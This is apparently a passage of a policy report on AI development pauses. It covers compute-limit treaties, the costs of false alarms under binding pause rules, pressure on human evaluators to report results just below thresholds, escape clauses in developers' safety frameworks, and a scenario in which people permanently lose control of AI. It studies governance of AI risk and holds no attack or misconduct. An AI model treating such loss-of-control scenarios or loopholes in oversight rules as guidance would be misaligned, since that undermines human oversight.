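The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than some existing models needed. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors physical access to them.

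Limits on computing power alone would not be enough, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. The agreement would also ban research into better general-purpose algorithms. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

The halt would be immediate rather than conditional. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that a halt is easier to verify before a model has them. They suggest conditions for ending the halt, including an alignment research field with a years-long record of success, but meeting these conditions could take decades.

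An agreement of that length would be hard to sustain under Gan's assumptions. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips to run existing AI models, and they acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that supply them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but they judge that this would sacrifice too much useful AI, so they rely on strong verification instead. Limiting growth in the world's stock of chips would be a less drastic way than destruction to preserve time for a response.

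Their proposal has an advantage over Gan's agreement in how it deals with cheating. The other countries would respond with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means, rather than restart their own research. A government that feared superintelligence could therefore carry out its threat without helping to build it. But coercing the United States or China, both nuclear powers, would also be dangerous, and each might doubt that the other would go through with it.

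Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and wrote that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop. They propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These steps could be useful even to governments that never accept the full halt. In Gan's example, cheaper monitoring adds about a year to the life of an agreement. Countries are more likely to have such monitoring ready if they start developing it before they need to pause.

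## What a binding rule costs when the threshold is wrong

Penalties, regulators and watchful rivals can all make a developer more likely to pause when its plan requires it, whether or not the plan is right. A miscalibrated threshold may cause a false alarm (a needless pause) or a miss (no pause when one is needed).

| Error | Cost to the developer | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing when the danger is low | Lost revenue, and perhaps its place in the industry | Customers wait longer for useful products, a less careful rival may take the lead, and people take the next warning less seriously |
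| Continuing when the danger is high | Its own share of the damage, plus lawsuits and lost trust | Nearly all of the harm, including harm to people who never used the model |

A developer that sets its own threshold will tend to set it too high, because it bears much of the harm from an unnecessary pause but little of the harm from a missed danger. An official may have an incentive to set it too low, because the public would blame the official for a disaster but probably not for a pause that delayed a medicine by a year.

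Making a pause rule binding mostly affects false alarms. The rule forces the developer to stop at the threshold but never to continue below it, so the developer can still stop if it sees an unexpected danger. The exception is when its staff stop worrying because the model is officially below the threshold.

### How many false alarms a rule can survive

In the 3-5-4 example, every trigger was genuine. Suppose instead that a share *q* of triggers are false alarms, in which a pause averts nothing, and that the rule is rigid, so the developer has to pause anyway. A genuine alarm still leaves the developer with 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. A false one leaves it with 3 − 5 = −2. On average, the rule is worth

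2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q.

A developer with discretion would continue every time, so nobody would believe its promise and it would end up with 0. The rigid rule is therefore better only if *q* is below one half. A longer pause lowers that limit. If the developer lost 6 by pausing instead of 5, the rule would be worth having only if fewer than a quarter of alarms were false.

Even a good test can give that many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that ten of every hundred models are dangerous and that the test classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags nine of the ten dangerous models and nine of the ninety harmless ones, so half of its alarms are false. A lower threshold might catch the tenth dangerous model, but if it flagged twenty harmless models in total, two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

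The limit of one half applies to the developer's interests. If the public puts the harm at 40 and agrees that the loss from pausing is 5, it should want the pause if fewer than seven in eight alarms are false. Developers and the public can therefore agree about how reliable a test is and still disagree about whether to bind anyone to it.

A developer may also accept a badly placed threshold because it doesn't expect to reach it. If the chance of a trigger is one in five, the promise is worth 2.8 − 0.8*q*, which is positive even if every alarm is false. So a developer's willingness to sign is poor evidence that the threshold is in the right place.

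### How much choice to leave the developer

The formula assumes that the developer cannot act on anything it knows about a particular alarm. In practice, its staff may have good reason to think that an alarm is false, and a rigid rule prevents them from using that knowledge. Discretion allows them to use it, but leaves the decision to people who want to continue. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) analyses this trade-off for a person dividing money between spending now and saving.

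The person learns θ, the value of spending now, before choosing how much money to spend, *c*, and how much to save, *k*. In advance, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and saving. At the time of the choice, temptation changes this to θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below one. The person can precommit by ruling out some choices before learning θ.

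A person who expects no news should rule out every choice except the best one, while someone who won't be tempted has no reason to rule out anything. There would also be no trade-off if an outsider could verify θ, the person's need to spend, because a contract could then state the right amount to spend in each case. But only the person observes θ, and when tempted they can always say that the need is great.

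Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person behaves like an untempted one whose need is θ/β. If that figure is higher than any need that could really occur, no news could justify the spending, and a rule that forbids it sacrifices nothing. The best minimum is a little stricter than this. It takes effect whenever θ is above a cutoff θₚ, which satisfies

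θₚ/β = the average value of θ above θₚ.

The table applies this formula to a need that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Weight on the future when tempted (β) | Cases in which the minimum decides how much to save |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.5 or less | All |

The range of possible news matters as much as the temptation. If the need could vary only between 0.9 and 1.1, the best rule would leave the person no choice even with a β of 0.9, because the news could never be important enough to justify the risk of overspending. In many cases the best rule is a simple minimum on saving, with complete freedom to save more, but for some patterns of need a more complicated rule does better.

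Amador and colleagues extend the result to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. In that case, the rule becomes a spending cap. Halac and Yared study governments facing persistent shocks and point out that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency.

A pause rule has a similar form: it sets a minimum level of caution and lets the developer be more careful. The analysis suggests that a rule suits a developer that is strongly tempted to continue and knows little that outsiders don't. It also shows that uncertainty about a threshold doesn't by itself justify discretion, which helps only if the developer will know more when the trigger comes than the rule's writers did, and can't prove what it knows. A developer with inconclusive tests is still tempted to continue, but has little private knowledge that would make discretion useful.

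The comparison is imperfect because a person can save slightly more or less, whereas a pause is usually all or nothing. The saver also bears all the harm from a mistake, but outsiders would bear most of the harm if a developer wrongly continued, which strengthens the case for a rule.

### An alarm that nobody could confirm

Nobody knows what share of AI alarms are false, partly because it is hard to tell whether even a single alarm is false. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards because of an alarm about novices using AI to build biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, that alarm was still unconfirmed nine months later.

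There was reason to worry in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. That summer, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

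The main test was whether participants could finish three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly on any of them. Among the participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, significantly more than the 63% of those without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 measures.

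These results make a large effect on novices less likely, but they don't show that the alarm was false. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with both AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who may be better able to use a model's advice and are closer to being a threat.

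A trial's design can also affect its result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based work. For one virology task, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the advantage AI could offer, since finding the right paper is part of the work.

Such trials can still narrow disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw Active Site's results and one another's estimates. The forecasters also expected that, if a future trial found a fivefold advantage from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

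The evidence arrived slowly, however. Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, when developers had already released more capable ones. If Anthropic's rule had required a pause until somebody settled the question, the company would have been idle for at least nine months, and the answer would have applied to an old model. Its rule required safeguards first, so the possible false alarm led to extra engineering work and annoyed some customers. Developers can tolerate many more false alarms when the required response is that mild.

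### When the consequence distorts the test

A severe consequence also puts pressure on the people who run the test. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgements.

Such pressure can distort a result without anyone lying. Suppose that the threshold is a score of 100 and that several defensible ways of testing a model give results between 90 and 115. If little depended on the result, the staff might take the middle of the range and report that the model had crossed the threshold. If crossing would halt the company's main business, they will look harder at the high results, asking whether the graders were too generous or the testers gave the model hints. Each question is reasonable, but nobody has the same motive to question the low results. After enough of these questions, the staff's best estimate falls to 97, below the threshold.

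The pressure to report a result below the threshold has the most effect when the evidence is ambiguous, which is likely near the threshold, where accuracy matters most. This in effect raises the threshold. The company has fewer false alarms, which saves it money, but it also misses more real dangers, which puts everyone else at risk. If the company controls the test, a rule with a harsher penalty may therefore prevent less harm than a milder one.

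Outsiders who suspect this will give less weight to any reassuring result. That also hurts an honest developer that tested its model fairly and found it safe, because it cannot easily show that it would have reported an unsafe result.

Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the consequence of the test, but a test without consequences cannot make a company pause. Independent evaluators, like the randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat, would reduce the pressure while keeping the consequence. They could be biased toward pausing, though, since they may fear blame for a disaster more than blame for a needless pause.

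### A trigger that came two years early

People can also measure a trigger accurately and still badly misjudge when it will be reached. In August 2013, the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%, so that households and businesses would spend without fear of an early rise. The Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) record an eight-to-one vote. The dissenter supported the idea but wanted a shorter time horizon in one of the conditions that would cancel the guidance.

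Unemployment was then 7.8%. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), the committee judged that unemployment was as likely to fall to 7% after its three-year forecast period as during it. In his speech *Crossing the threshold to recovery*, Carney (2013), the Bank's governor, put the chance of reaching 7% by mid-2015 at only one in three. By November, the Bank had brought its forecast forward by 18 months, as City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported. The economist Costas Milas still thought the fall might take until the second quarter of 2016.

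| When the Bank made the forecast | When it expected unemployment to reach 7% |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | Even odds by about the third quarter of 2016 |
| November 2013 | Two-in-five chance by the fourth quarter of 2014 |
| February 2014 | Probably by spring 2014 |

The rate for the three months to February 2014 was 6.9%. It had reached the Bank's threshold about half a year after the announcement, and more than two years earlier than the Bank first forecast.

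The economy had grown faster than expected, but the Bank had also expected productivity to rise, which would have let companies expand without hiring so many people. Productivity barely improved, and almost half a million more people found jobs in six months. The Bank had been using unemployment as an indicator of slack, the economy's unused capacity. According to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), it chose unemployment because the figure is less volatile than some alternatives, rarely needs large revisions and is widely understood. Those qualities make a trigger hard to dispute, but they don't ensure that it tracks what the planner cares about. As unemployment neared the threshold, the Bank estimated that the economy still had slack worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP, and it lowered its estimate of the normal unemployment rate.

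A rule that required higher interest rates at 7% unemployment would have slowed the economy while the Bank of England still wanted it to grow. The Bank avoided this because reaching 7% only obliged it to reassess. Governor Mark Carney had called the threshold a "staging post" and warned that nobody should treat it as a trigger for raising rates. The Bank kept its rate at 0.5% and issued new guidance without a numerical threshold. The Independent described this as a forced overhaul of a flagship policy only six months old, but the Bank's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) noted little reaction in financial markets.

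An early trigger would be harder on an AI developer than on the Bank, because the Bank's restriction ended at the threshold, whereas a pause plan's restriction begins there. A developer that expected to have three years to prepare its safeguards but reached the threshold in six months might have to pause for most of the remaining two and a half years.

People planning AI pauses face the same choice of measure as the Bank. Anyone with the right records can count the computing power used to train a model, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. Active Site struggled to estimate the kind of measure that is closer to the danger, such as how much a model helps a novice.

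### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Even if the threshold is right, nobody knows how long a pause will have to last, because that depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who wants to make two promises before knowing how long that will be. One is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe at any moment. The other is a deadline, under which no AI capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

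Gan's scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Getting from the first to the second at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The ceiling on risk is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry a risk of 2.82 a month, a rate at which a catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average.

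The regulator can check whether the two promises are compatible in four steps:

1. The final model's risk is 2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the risk about 5.8 times.
2. If developers put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are 30 months in all.
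4. If safety research is only *a* times as productive as assumed, the job takes 17.2/*a* months. This fits into 30 months only if *a* is at least 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57.

If safety research is half as productive as assumed, it will need more than 34 months, and no rule will let a regulator keep both promises. A regulator who cannot rule out productivity below 0.57 therefore cannot guarantee both.

Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69. Developers spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develop AI on the original schedule, a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, they need only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. At 0.69, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe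 from 75% to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. The analysis does not settle whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

If the regulator has overestimated productivity, the choice of rule determines whether the result is more delay or more danger. A rule that slows development to hold risk at the ceiling causes the planned 12 months of delay if the estimate is right, 25 months if productivity is half the estimate, and 52 if it is a quarter. A pause of fixed length ends on schedule, but the final models are more dangerous than planned. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can even raise the risk, because dangerous models stay in use for longer at each stage. In that case, one rule that slows development by cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

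The scenario's inputs are judgements. The 18 months, the 75% and the 12 months all come from the AI Futures Project, as does a guess that outside risk assessors with government backing could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan used that guess to work out how productive safety research would have to be. The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a quantity that nobody has measured. Other forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely.

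The result is much more sensitive to the judgement about the speed of safety research than to those about the final model's danger and the risk ceiling. If the final model were only a tenth as dangerous and the ceiling stayed the same, the research would take at least 7.4 months, and the required productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.25. A ceiling ten times stricter would raise it to about 0.90. These changes are modest for a tenfold difference because each halving of the risk takes the same time however large the risk is. But if the research is half as productive, it takes twice as long.

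Regulators may not need to know that speed before they commit to anything. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), tests rules that fix the shares of computing power for safety research, capability research and customers. In these tests, choosing the shares before learning how safety research works worsens outcomes only slightly, unless safety research also makes models more capable. That exception could matter a great deal, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

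## Escape clauses

In the 3-5-4 example, a rigid pause rule is better than no rule only if fewer than half of the alarms are false. An escape clause, which states when the developer need not pause, could prevent pauses for false alarms. But the developer could also use the clause as an excuse to continue when the alarm is genuine.

### What a way out is worth

As before, a pause prevents harm worth 4 when an alarm is genuine and none when it is false, and *q* is the share of alarms that are false.

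If outsiders can verify that an alarm is false, the clause can let the developer continue only in those cases. The developer still gets 2 when the alarm is genuine, but gets 3 when it is false. If q is the probability that an alarm is false, the rule's average payoff is 2(1 − q) + 3q, or 2 + q.

If outsiders cannot verify whether an alarm is genuine, the developer will call every alarm false, because it gains 1 by continuing rather than pausing even when the alarm is genuine. Rivals and recruits foresee this and never believe its promise to pause, so the promise's value falls to 0.

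A third option is to let the developer continue whenever it likes, for a fee. A fee above 1 makes the developer prefer to pause in a genuine alarm, and a fee below 5 leaves it willing to pay and continue in a false one. Any fee between 1 and 5 therefore separates the two kinds of alarm without an outsider examining the evidence. If the fee is *f*, the rule is worth 2 + (1 − f)q to the developer.

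| Share of alarms that are false | Rigid rule | Exit if outsiders confirm a false alarm | Exit on the developer's word | Exit for a fee of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | −1 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.25 |

Real alarms also vary in severity. With a fee of 2, the developer continues whenever it thinks a pause would avert harm it values at less than 3. If the public values the same harm ten times as highly, it wants a pause whenever the developer's valuation is above 0.5, which would require a fee of 4.5. The developer and the public could therefore agree to a fee for leaving the pause but disagree about its size.

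### Kept in ordinary cases, broken in extreme ones

The economist Susanne Lohmann analysed an exit of this kind in 1992. She started from Rogoff's strict central banker, who does too little for employment when a large shock hits. In her model, the government can still override the banker by dismissing them, but it incurs a fixed penalty if it does.

After a small shock, the government would gain less from overriding the banker than the override would cost, so it accepts the banker's decision. The gain grows with the square of the employment gap that the government wants to close, so doubling the gap quadruples the gain. When the gap is large enough, the government would be willing to override the banker, who anticipates this and gives way just enough to avoid dismissal. In Lohmann's model, society does best when the cost is above zero but not prohibitive, because a zero cost gives the government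 full discretion again and a prohibitive one lets the banker stay strict through a depression.

A developer could copy this by giving a cautious safety officer the power to pause and letting the board overrule the officer if it accepts some penalty. If the board never does so, outsiders should be careful about what they infer, because the officer may have given way whenever the board cared enough to overrule.

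In Lohmann's model, an extreme shock is a good reason to depart from the rule because the public also wants to protect jobs. The comparison fails on this important point, because a developer's strongest reason to leave a pause plan may simply be that the race has become more intense. Suppose pausing would lower its payoff by 15 instead of 5. In a genuine alarm, it would gain 11 by continuing, so it would willingly pay a fee of 2. The developer would abandon the pause when commercial pressure was greatest, which might also be when the danger was greatest. A fee that rose with the company's value would deter this better than a fixed sum.

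### The same fee, two outcomes

The right fee may still fail if people expect the developer to pay it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, showed how this can happen to a government that promises to hold its exchange rate fixed but may devalue in a crisis. A devaluation has a political cost, *c*, for the government. It will devalue when

s(φ + k + u)² ≥ c,

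where *u* is the size of the shock, *k* is the permanent shortfall in employment that tempts the government to devalue, φ is the devaluation people expect on average, and *s* is a positive constant.

The problem comes from φ. Workers who expect a devaluation ask for higher wages beforehand. If the government then holds the exchange rate, those wages put people out of work, which gives it more reason to devalue. The same value of *c* can therefore lead to two outcomes, as in one of Obstfeld's numerical examples. The last column shows how much larger, in percent, typical shocks would have to be for a government that could bind itself perfectly to do as badly.

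| What people expect | Chance of devaluation each period | Average expected devaluation | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation only in a severe crisis | 13.5% | 0.48% | 190% |
| Frequent devaluation | 44.6% | 1.75% | 265% |
| No devaluation, because the rate is fixed permanently | 0 | 0 | 216% |

The escape clause is better than a permanently fixed exchange rate if people expect the government to use it rarely, but worse if they expect frequent use. Another example has three possible outcomes, and in the worst one the government devalues nearly every time.

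Rivals could do the same to a pause plan. Suppose the developer loses 5 by pausing if its rivals expect a pause and hold back, but 8 if the rivals expect the developer to continue and so race ahead themselves. The exit fee is 2. In a genuine alarm, if rivals hold back, pausing leaves the developer 1 worse off and paying the fee leaves it 2 worse off, so it pauses, as they expected. If they race ahead, pausing leaves it 4 worse off, so it pays the fee and continues, again as they expected.

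A fee between 4 and 5 would make the developer pause in every genuine alarm, whatever its rivals expected, and still let it avoid pausing in false ones. That is a much narrower range than 1 to 5. Obstfeld warns that nobody knows the structure of an economy well enough to set such costs accurately, and the effect of a pause on an AI company is at least as hard to estimate.

### Which excuses outsiders accept

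Some escape clauses have worked for a long time. Before 1914, countries on the gold standard promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. According to *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992), people understood that a government could suspend the promise during a major war if it returned to the old price after the war and a period of adjustment. Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed them at the old price in 1821. The exception helped governments borrow in wartime because lenders expected to be repaid in gold eventually.

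A war is hard to fake, and everyone can see when it ends. Bordo and Kydland add that an ideal rule would list many exceptions, but a practical one may include only the most important, because a longer list would make it harder for the public to tell whether the government still meant to follow the original plan.

The most common exception in AI policies applies when a rival with weaker safeguards is close behind or already ahead. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies keep their newest models and many of their safeguards private. In a close race it may also be true most of the time, so the rule would rarely apply. It also isn't obvious when the developer would have to start following the rule again.

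International trade agreements instead penalize governments for using an escape clause. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government could temporarily protect an industry from imports, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that governments use an escape clause constantly if the penalty is too small, and abandon the agreement under severe domestic pressure if it is too large. They also find that governments are more willing to sign an agreement that has an escape clause, because they don't know how much pressure they will face later.

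Governments could often avoid paying compensation by accusing foreign companies of selling goods unfairly cheaply, which let them protect the same industry. AI developers can also bypass their escape clauses by redefining the threshold or rewriting the policy, which is easier than using them. Halac and Yared similarly distinguish countries whose budget rules contain formal escape clauses from France and Germany, which abandoned their rules less formally in 2003. If using a clause carries a heavy penalty, amending the policy therefore needs to carry an equally heavy one, or nobody will use the clause.

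The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on who is watching. Lohmann makes this point in an essay on what makes institutions binding (Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*). Voters notice when a government fires the head of the central bank, because it makes the front page, but few know whether the bank has missed a money supply target. Specialists do know, and they can understand a complicated excuse. Millions of voters cannot coordinate a response to such subtle details, so they punish simple, visible breaches, and may do so even when a breach is justified.

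A developer that writes a long, careful escape clause is in effect choosing to be judged by specialists, who will be fairer than the public but have less power to punish it for a bad excuse.

### What the policies allow

The model clause that METR published in 2023 sets demanding conditions. It lets a developer continue past its limits in some scenarios if the developer believes that other companies' scaling poses an unacceptably high risk. The developer must first have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and must keep working with governments on immediate limits that would cover all developers, including itself. It must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that "their scaling is no longer safe". The danger it admits to must be immediate and must include danger from its own systems.

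The developer decides for itself whether the conditions hold. But if it uses the clause, it can't keep assuring officials that its models are safe. The shorter escape clause in Karnofsky's 2024 paper contains no such admission of risk.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to loosen its safeguards, which could spare it a pause while it finishes them, if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 10 and the rival's scored 2, the clause could let OpenAI drop to 3. A third company with a similar clause that used OpenAI as its benchmark would then have to stay above 3. Safeguards loosened under such clauses therefore could not fall to the level of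 the least careful company whose model is dangerous enough to count.

Google DeepMind and Meta include the comparison with rivals in the risk assessment itself, through the marginal-risk wording described earlier. A company that relies on this wording does not have to announce an exception, because under its policy it has not made one.

| Policy | What the developer must show in order to continue | Who judges | What it has to disclose |
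|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model clause, 2023 | Rivals' scaling is unacceptably dangerous, and other remedies have failed | The developer | Tells staff, board and authorities that its own scaling is unsafe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system with weaker safeguards, and loosening its own adds little risk | OpenAI | Acknowledges the change publicly and shares information showing that it is still the more careful |
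| Google DeepMind, third version | Deployment adds little to the risk from rivals' models | Google DeepMind | No announcement of an exception |
| Meta, 2025 | The model would not "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Meta | No announcement of an exception |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and safety officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Publishes its reasoning in a risk report, with redactions |

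Anthropic's current policy reverses the usual arrangement. Continuing is now the default, and an appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic must delay. The delay requirements apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

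In the most likely situation, which falls between these two, a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has neither a safe lead nor uniformly careful rivals, so the appendix does not require a delay. A single reckless company releases it from the second commitment, and the first is unlikely to apply for long because the leading American companies are so close together. The appendix also acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since April 2026, the policy has also said that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

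If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, which preserves part of METR's admission of danger. But METR's clause requires a developer to have exhausted its other options, while Anthropic only has to describe the steps it took.

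Most developers have looser ways out than any of these. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave low marks for promises to halt development, and scores across all their criteria were also low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks.

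Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing, and often leave unclear who has the final say or a veto. A company that has promised only to consider a pause doesn't need an escape clause, because it can consider one and decide against it without breaking its promise. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a developer with a vague framework might still behave well. The scores also predate Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally.

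### Should Anthropic have used its clause first?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to certain safeguards, but an escape clause let it lower them if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. It later dropped the commitment. Some people thought it should have waited until it had to invoke the clause, because acknowledging the risk might have alarmed the public into demanding regulation.

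Karnofsky opposed waiting, though he did not think it would obviously have been wrong. He expected that invoking the escape clause in an environment like that of February 2026 would alarm nobody, because the evidence of danger would still be inconclusive. Rivals would learn that a company can drop its commitments without consequence once they become inconvenient. While the company waited, staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and one around safeguards that the company did not expect to finish.

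Karnofsky also thought that METR's wording, which he had helped develop, relied on tests to reveal danger more clearly than they do. This is a defect in the clause, because when tests are inconclusive, a company cannot honestly declare that its scaling poses an immediate catastrophic risk, and so can't meet the condition for continuing. It has to pause, exaggerate what it knows or change the policy. In February 2026, Karnofsky did not believe that the risk from Anthropic's models was high, so by his assessment the company could not have used METR's clause truthfully then.

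Events since then give his prediction some support. Investors bought Anthropic's shares nine days after its November announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research. But this was a weak test, because the company said AI progress was speeding up and did not say its own work was unsafe. A plain admission of danger from a leading developer would be more like the firing of a central banker, which ordinary voters notice, than like a missed technical target.

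The political environment also changed faster than Karnofsky seems to have expected. By the autumn, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress and Amodei were asking for new limits on AI. An admission in October would probably have found a more receptive audience than one in February. By giving up the promise early, Anthropic lost the chance to make that admission when it might have mattered. But nobody could have been sure of this in February, and keeping the promise until October would have prolonged the pressure on the company's risk assessments that Karnofsky described.

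Anthropic could have fixed the escape clause instead of removing the promise. A developer in the grey zone can truthfully say that it can no longer show its model is safe, that its policy therefore calls for a pause, and that it is continuing because of particular rivals. Anthropic had already said in May 2025 that it could no longer show its model was safe with respect to biological weapons. An escape clause that required these statements would not have forced it to overstate the danger or to stop for years. Governments might have ignored the statements, as Karnofsky feared. But they would have had a developer's written admission that it was breaking its own safety rule, and a reason to ask its rivals whether they could show that their models were safe.

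## Rules that adjust as evidence arrives

An escape clause lets a developer set aside a rule that turns out to be wrong. A limit can also be designed to adjust as people learn more, so that whoever set it has less reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that cannot bind itself. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this regulator never has a clear reason to drop one kind of adjustable limit.

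### Learning by scaling up and by waiting

In their model, a firm decides in each period how far, if at all, to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. At first, nobody knows whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. Scaling up further increases society's gains if it is beneficial and society's losses if it is harmful.

The firm and the regulator learn in two ways. They learn by doing when a higher level reveals something new, as when a developer trains a larger model and finds out what it can do. They learn by waiting when the level stays the same and researchers study the existing model or a slow side effect appears. Scaling up may lock in a harmful technology, while waiting delays the gains from a good one. Some dangers may become visible only at a large scale and after enough time. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and may know more.

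The firm's interests also differ from society's. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex and *g*(0) = 0. Convexity makes the firm more willing than society to gamble, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any level in any period. It doesn't know what the firm will learn or how far the firm's interests diverge from society's, so it judges each policy by its worst result across all the possibilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and uses that path as a cap, *c*ₜ, on the firm's level, *l*ₜ. The charge in period *t* is

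φₜ = 0 if lₜ ≤ cₜ, and infinite if lₜ > cₜ.

The firm can go slower than the cap without paying anything. The cap for later periods depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology can stay at level 0, run as a pilot at level 1, or run at full scale at level 3. It has a 40% chance of being beneficial. In each of two periods, society gains an amount equal to the level if the technology is beneficial and loses that amount if it is harmful. The firm counts the gains in full but only a quarter of the harm. Everyone learns by the second period whether the technology is harmful, but only if it runs in the first.

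| Policy | What the firm does | Society's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Full scale at once | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Cap of 1 in both periods | Pilot in both periods | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ban | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 1, rising to 3 after good news | Pilot, then full scale if the technology is beneficial | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Under the adaptive cap, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.6 in the second (a 40% chance of gaining 3, minus a 60% chance of losing 1). The fixed cap is worse than a ban because society bears the risk of the pilot and then does not use the result.

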